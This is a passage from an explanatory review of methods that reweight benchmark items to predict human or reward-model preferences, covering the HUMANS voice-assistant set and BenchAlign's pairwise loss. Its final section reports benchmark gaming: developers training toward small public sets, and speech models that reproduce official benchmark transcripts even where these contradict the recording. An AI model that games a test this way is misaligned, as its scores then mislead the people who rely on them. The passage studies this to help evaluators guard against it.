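With 100 chosen items, fitting the weights raised accuracy from 82.8% to 88.3%. There are only 21 pairs, so each counts for 4.8 percentage points, and the gain is little more than one pair. The difference between 100 weighted items and the full weighted benchmark is about half a pair, which is very weak evidence that a small set predicts better than a large one.

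The published standard errors, about 0.3 points for the chosen sets, make the results look more certain than they are. They measure only how much accuracy varied between selections of items, so they leave out how much it would vary with other assistants. The 21 pairs are also not independent, because each assistant appears in six of them.

The study gives better evidence that fitting weights to random items reduces accuracy when few models have been rated. Accuracy fell at every set size tested, by more than seven points with 100 items. Fitting improved accuracy for chosen items in sets of 50 or more, perhaps because each chosen item represents a larger group and is less likely to match the ratings by accident. Without fitted weights, 100 chosen items and 100 random ones predicted satisfaction about equally well.

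Even the gain on chosen items may have little to do with what users value. The full unweighted benchmark failed to order four pairs correctly, and each includes GPT-4o-audio-preview or GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI. A regression could correct some of these errors by giving more weight to items on which OpenAI's models do well. Leaving out OpenAI's models would test this, but would leave only four of the seven assistants for fitting.

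The test also gives the method some information about the unseen assistants. Gan and colleagues chose the items using the benchmark results of all 18 models, including the seven that people rated. This is a smaller problem than the one in the first test because they did not use the held-out ratings. But a new assistant would be harder to predict.

The released version of HUMANS uses weights fitted to all seven assistants, with one set of weights for overall satisfaction and one for each of the other four ratings. Having separate weights probably adds little, because every pair of ratings had a correlation of at least 0.946 across the seven assistants. With correlations that high, the data can hardly be used to separate sounding natural from understanding speech well.

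### BenchAlign and its pairwise loss

A fitted set can be tested much more thoroughly if thousands of models have ratings. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used results for 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection that has since closed. Its method, BenchAlign, learns a weight for each question so that the total score ranks models in the preferred order.

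Let sᵢ be model i's weighted total. For every pair in which model i should rank above model j, the method calculates the loss

log[1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred model wins, with each model's weighted total as its strength. It is 0.69 if the two totals are equal, 0.13 if the preferred model leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

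In its simplest form, training repeatedly changes each question's weight w in proportion to

(xᵢ − xⱼ) / [1 + e^(sᵢ − sⱼ)]

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two models' scores on the question. If both models got the question right or both got it wrong, the question's weight does not change. The weight rises if only the preferred model got it right and falls if only the other model did. The changes are largest for pairs that the current weights put in the wrong order.

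Gutierrez and colleagues did not have human ratings for thousands of models, so they used reward models to create the target rankings. Each reward model scored the language models' answers to IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with precise instructions. The researchers excluded IFEval from the questions available for reweighting, which left 21,065 questions in 52 tasks.

They then fitted the weights to smaller models and tested those weights on larger ones. In the hardest test, they used 3,852 models with fewer than 70 billion parameters to predict the ranking of 142 larger ones. The table shows Spearman correlations with four target rankings. ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA are the reward models.

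| Method | Helpfulness, ArmoRM | Helpfulness, GPT2 | Honesty, ArmoRM | Honesty, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| *metabench* selection | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* selection | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Best single task | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| BenchAlign | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The *metabench* and *tinyBenchmarks* selections did about as well as the full question set, because they are designed to reproduce its score. BenchAlign did much better on three of the four targets. For ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking, weighting the questions equally put 54% of model pairs in the correct order, while BenchAlign put 78% in the correct order.

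The best single task is a stronger baseline. On the GPT2 target, it was only 0.03 worse than BenchAlign, a difference much smaller than the margins of error. A developer who knows which existing task best matches its users' preferences could therefore get part of the benefit without learning thousands of weights.

BenchAlign can also fail. When the target was verbosity, its correlation for the largest models was −0.04, compared with 0.36 for the best single task. Reweighting existing voice benchmarks may therefore fail to capture complaints about long replies. Gutierrez and colleagues recommend using the method only where a benchmark already has some positive relationship with the target.

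### What the weights mean

The weights cannot be read as a list of what the target rewards. In a separate test, Gutierrez and colleagues used scores on physics questions as the target and drew the source questions from geometry and five of the tasks least related to physics. The most heavily weighted questions included one about finding a lost gradebook and one that asked for a rap without certain words, while several geometry questions had weights near zero.

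When the researchers repeated the fitting for another target with different random seeds, the questions with the highest weights overlapped by 86% to 91% on average, so the weights were not random. BenchAlign seems to find stable combinations of questions that rank models correctly, even if the questions' subjects have no obvious connection with the target. A large weight therefore doesn't show that users want more of what the question tests.

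BenchAlign also allows negative weights, which lower a model's total for a correct answer. These can help prediction if the less preferred models happen to do better on a question. But a score with negative weights is hard to justify to developers, who could raise it by making their models give wrong answers.

### How many models and questions are needed

Gutierrez and colleagues estimate that reweighting takes around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions if nobody knows in advance which ones are most informative. They added models from smallest to largest, and models with less than a billion parameters can be too weak to give meaningful results on these benchmarks, so a sample with a mix of sizes might need fewer models.

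They also looked for small groups of models that would have been enough to fit the weights. They sorted the models by size, fitted weights to each group of neighbours in the list, and kept the group that gave the best result on the target models. In 11 of 12 cases, a group of 20 or fewer gave a result within the margin of error of the result from all the models.

This shows that good groups exist, but it doesn't show that a developer could find one. Trying many groups and keeping the best also favors groups that did well by chance. In one case, the best group of ten models for predicting the ranking of models with at least 30 billion parameters averaged 0.4 billion parameters. Models that small had been useless when the researchers started with the smallest ones, so this group may have succeeded partly by chance.

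Gutierrez and colleagues looked for a rule for choosing good groups of models. When they fitted weights to one of five model families at a time, the best of the five was the target family itself in 11 of 24 cases. They say this is not very different from choosing at random, but a random choice would match in only about five cases. The evidence is weak because the cases overlap, but a developer may still do better by including close relatives of the models it wants to rank.

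A smaller question set can be good enough for average models but lose information needed to rank the largest ones. After *metabench* narrowed the set to 1,500 questions, BenchAlign's correlation with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking was 0.68 for models with at least 13 billion parameters, compared with 0.67 using all questions. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.57.

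### Reward models are not people

BenchAlign uses a larger sample than HUMANS, and its tests show that weights can carry over to unseen models, but its targets are scores produced by software. The ArmoRM helpfulness score is learned from human ratings, while the honesty targets are based on GPT-4's judgements. If a reward model scores long or confident answers higher than people do, BenchAlign will learn to predict that bias.

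The targets also cover a narrow kind of use. IFEval sets tasks like listing 100 names in capital letters, which is very different from a conversation about a delayed flight. Gutierrez and colleagues tested four other reward models on answers to mathematics questions, where BenchAlign's correlations for the largest models were between 0.34 and 0.65. The method is therefore not limited to IFEval, but this still does not test it against human preferences.

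The models also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because many of the larger ones belong to the Llama and Qwen families, and related models tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. The published margins of error were calculated as if the models were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

### What the human data would cost

One study had human ratings for only seven models, and the other used about 1,000 models without human ratings. At HUMANS' rate of about 111 conversations per model, rating 1,000 models would take about 111,000 conversations and cost between $300,000 and $440,000 in participant payments. Rating 20 would cost between $6,100 and $8,900, which many companies could afford, but BenchAlign could choose a group that small only with hindsight.

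Researchers could also spread the same number of conversations over more assistants. All 18 models in HUMANS already had benchmark results, and 776 conversations would have provided 43 for each. If the other 11 varied as much as the seven did, the reliability of the average ratings would have fallen from about 95% to 88%. But researchers could have fitted the regression to more than twice as many models and tested it on 153 pairs instead of 21.

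More assistants would also make the final result much more informative. Suppose a fitted set's scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings of assistants not used in the fitting. With seven such assistants, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.99, and with 20, from 0.76 to 0.96. A company that plans to use a fitted set for important decisions should therefore spend part of its budget on assistants reserved for testing.

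### Refitting for new models

Weights fitted to old models may not suit new ones. When Gutierrez and colleagues tested BenchAlign on a random tenth of the models, held out from fitting, its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking. The correlation was 0.71 for models larger than any used in fitting. Moving to a new generation of models lowered it less. Weights fitted to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking of later Llama and Qwen models, compared with 0.60 for equal weights.

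HUMANS has much less data to support such extrapolation. Its newest models date from 2025, and only seven have ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that even benchmark scores are hard to predict for stronger models. Satisfaction is probably at least as hard to predict, because an assistant may also improve in ways that the benchmark does not test.

Gan and colleagues suggest that researchers who add new tasks can choose items and fit weights again using the existing human ratings. They still have to run the rated assistants on the new tasks, which is possible only while those assistants remain available. Helm and colleagues designed their method partly to estimate a known model's missing scores from stored answers, so it might fill some gaps, but it hasn't been tested for fitting human preferences.

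Gan and colleagues recommend collecting new ratings for substantially new types of model. Adding one assistant at the original rate would cost about $300 to $440 in payments. But new ratings may not be comparable with old ones, because people who get used to better assistants may become harder to please. Researchers can check this by including one or two of the old assistants in each new round. If the old assistants' ratings have fallen, people are probably rating more harshly, and fitting old and new ratings together without a correction would make the new assistants look worse than they are.

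### Training towards a small public set

A small public set is also easier to exploit than a large one. If all items count equally, memorising ten answers can raise a score by up to 10 percentage points on a set of 100 items, but by only about 0.06 points on a set of 15,964. Fitted weights can make this worse, because a developer can see which items matter most. Gan and colleagues have published the items and weights for HUMANS, and warn that developers could raise their scores without improving their assistants.

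Speech recognition already shows signs of this problem. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird argue in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that models can learn patterns specific to public voice benchmarks without getting better at the task. According to a summary by Plushcap (2026), the study tested 11 open models, and several leading ones reproduced a benchmark's official transcript even where it contradicted the recording. These models often did so less on new recordings of a similar kind. One of the benchmarks was LibriSpeech, the source of two of the 40 tasks in HUMANS.

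Such training would make the predicted satisfaction too high. The fitted weights work only if a new assistant with the same results as a popular one is also pleasant to use. An assistant that has memorised the answers can get those results without being pleasant to use.

Developers of a fitted set can make this harder by regularly replacing its items. Each chosen item represents a cluster, so another item from the same cluster can often replace it. Refitting the weights for HUMANS would require no new conversations or benchmark runs, because the seven rated assistants have already answered all 15,964 items. But those items also come from public benchmarks, so a private set would offer better protection. Its owner would have to run the rated assistants on the private items once. The owner could then compare each new assistant's public and private scores before trusting the predicted satisfaction.
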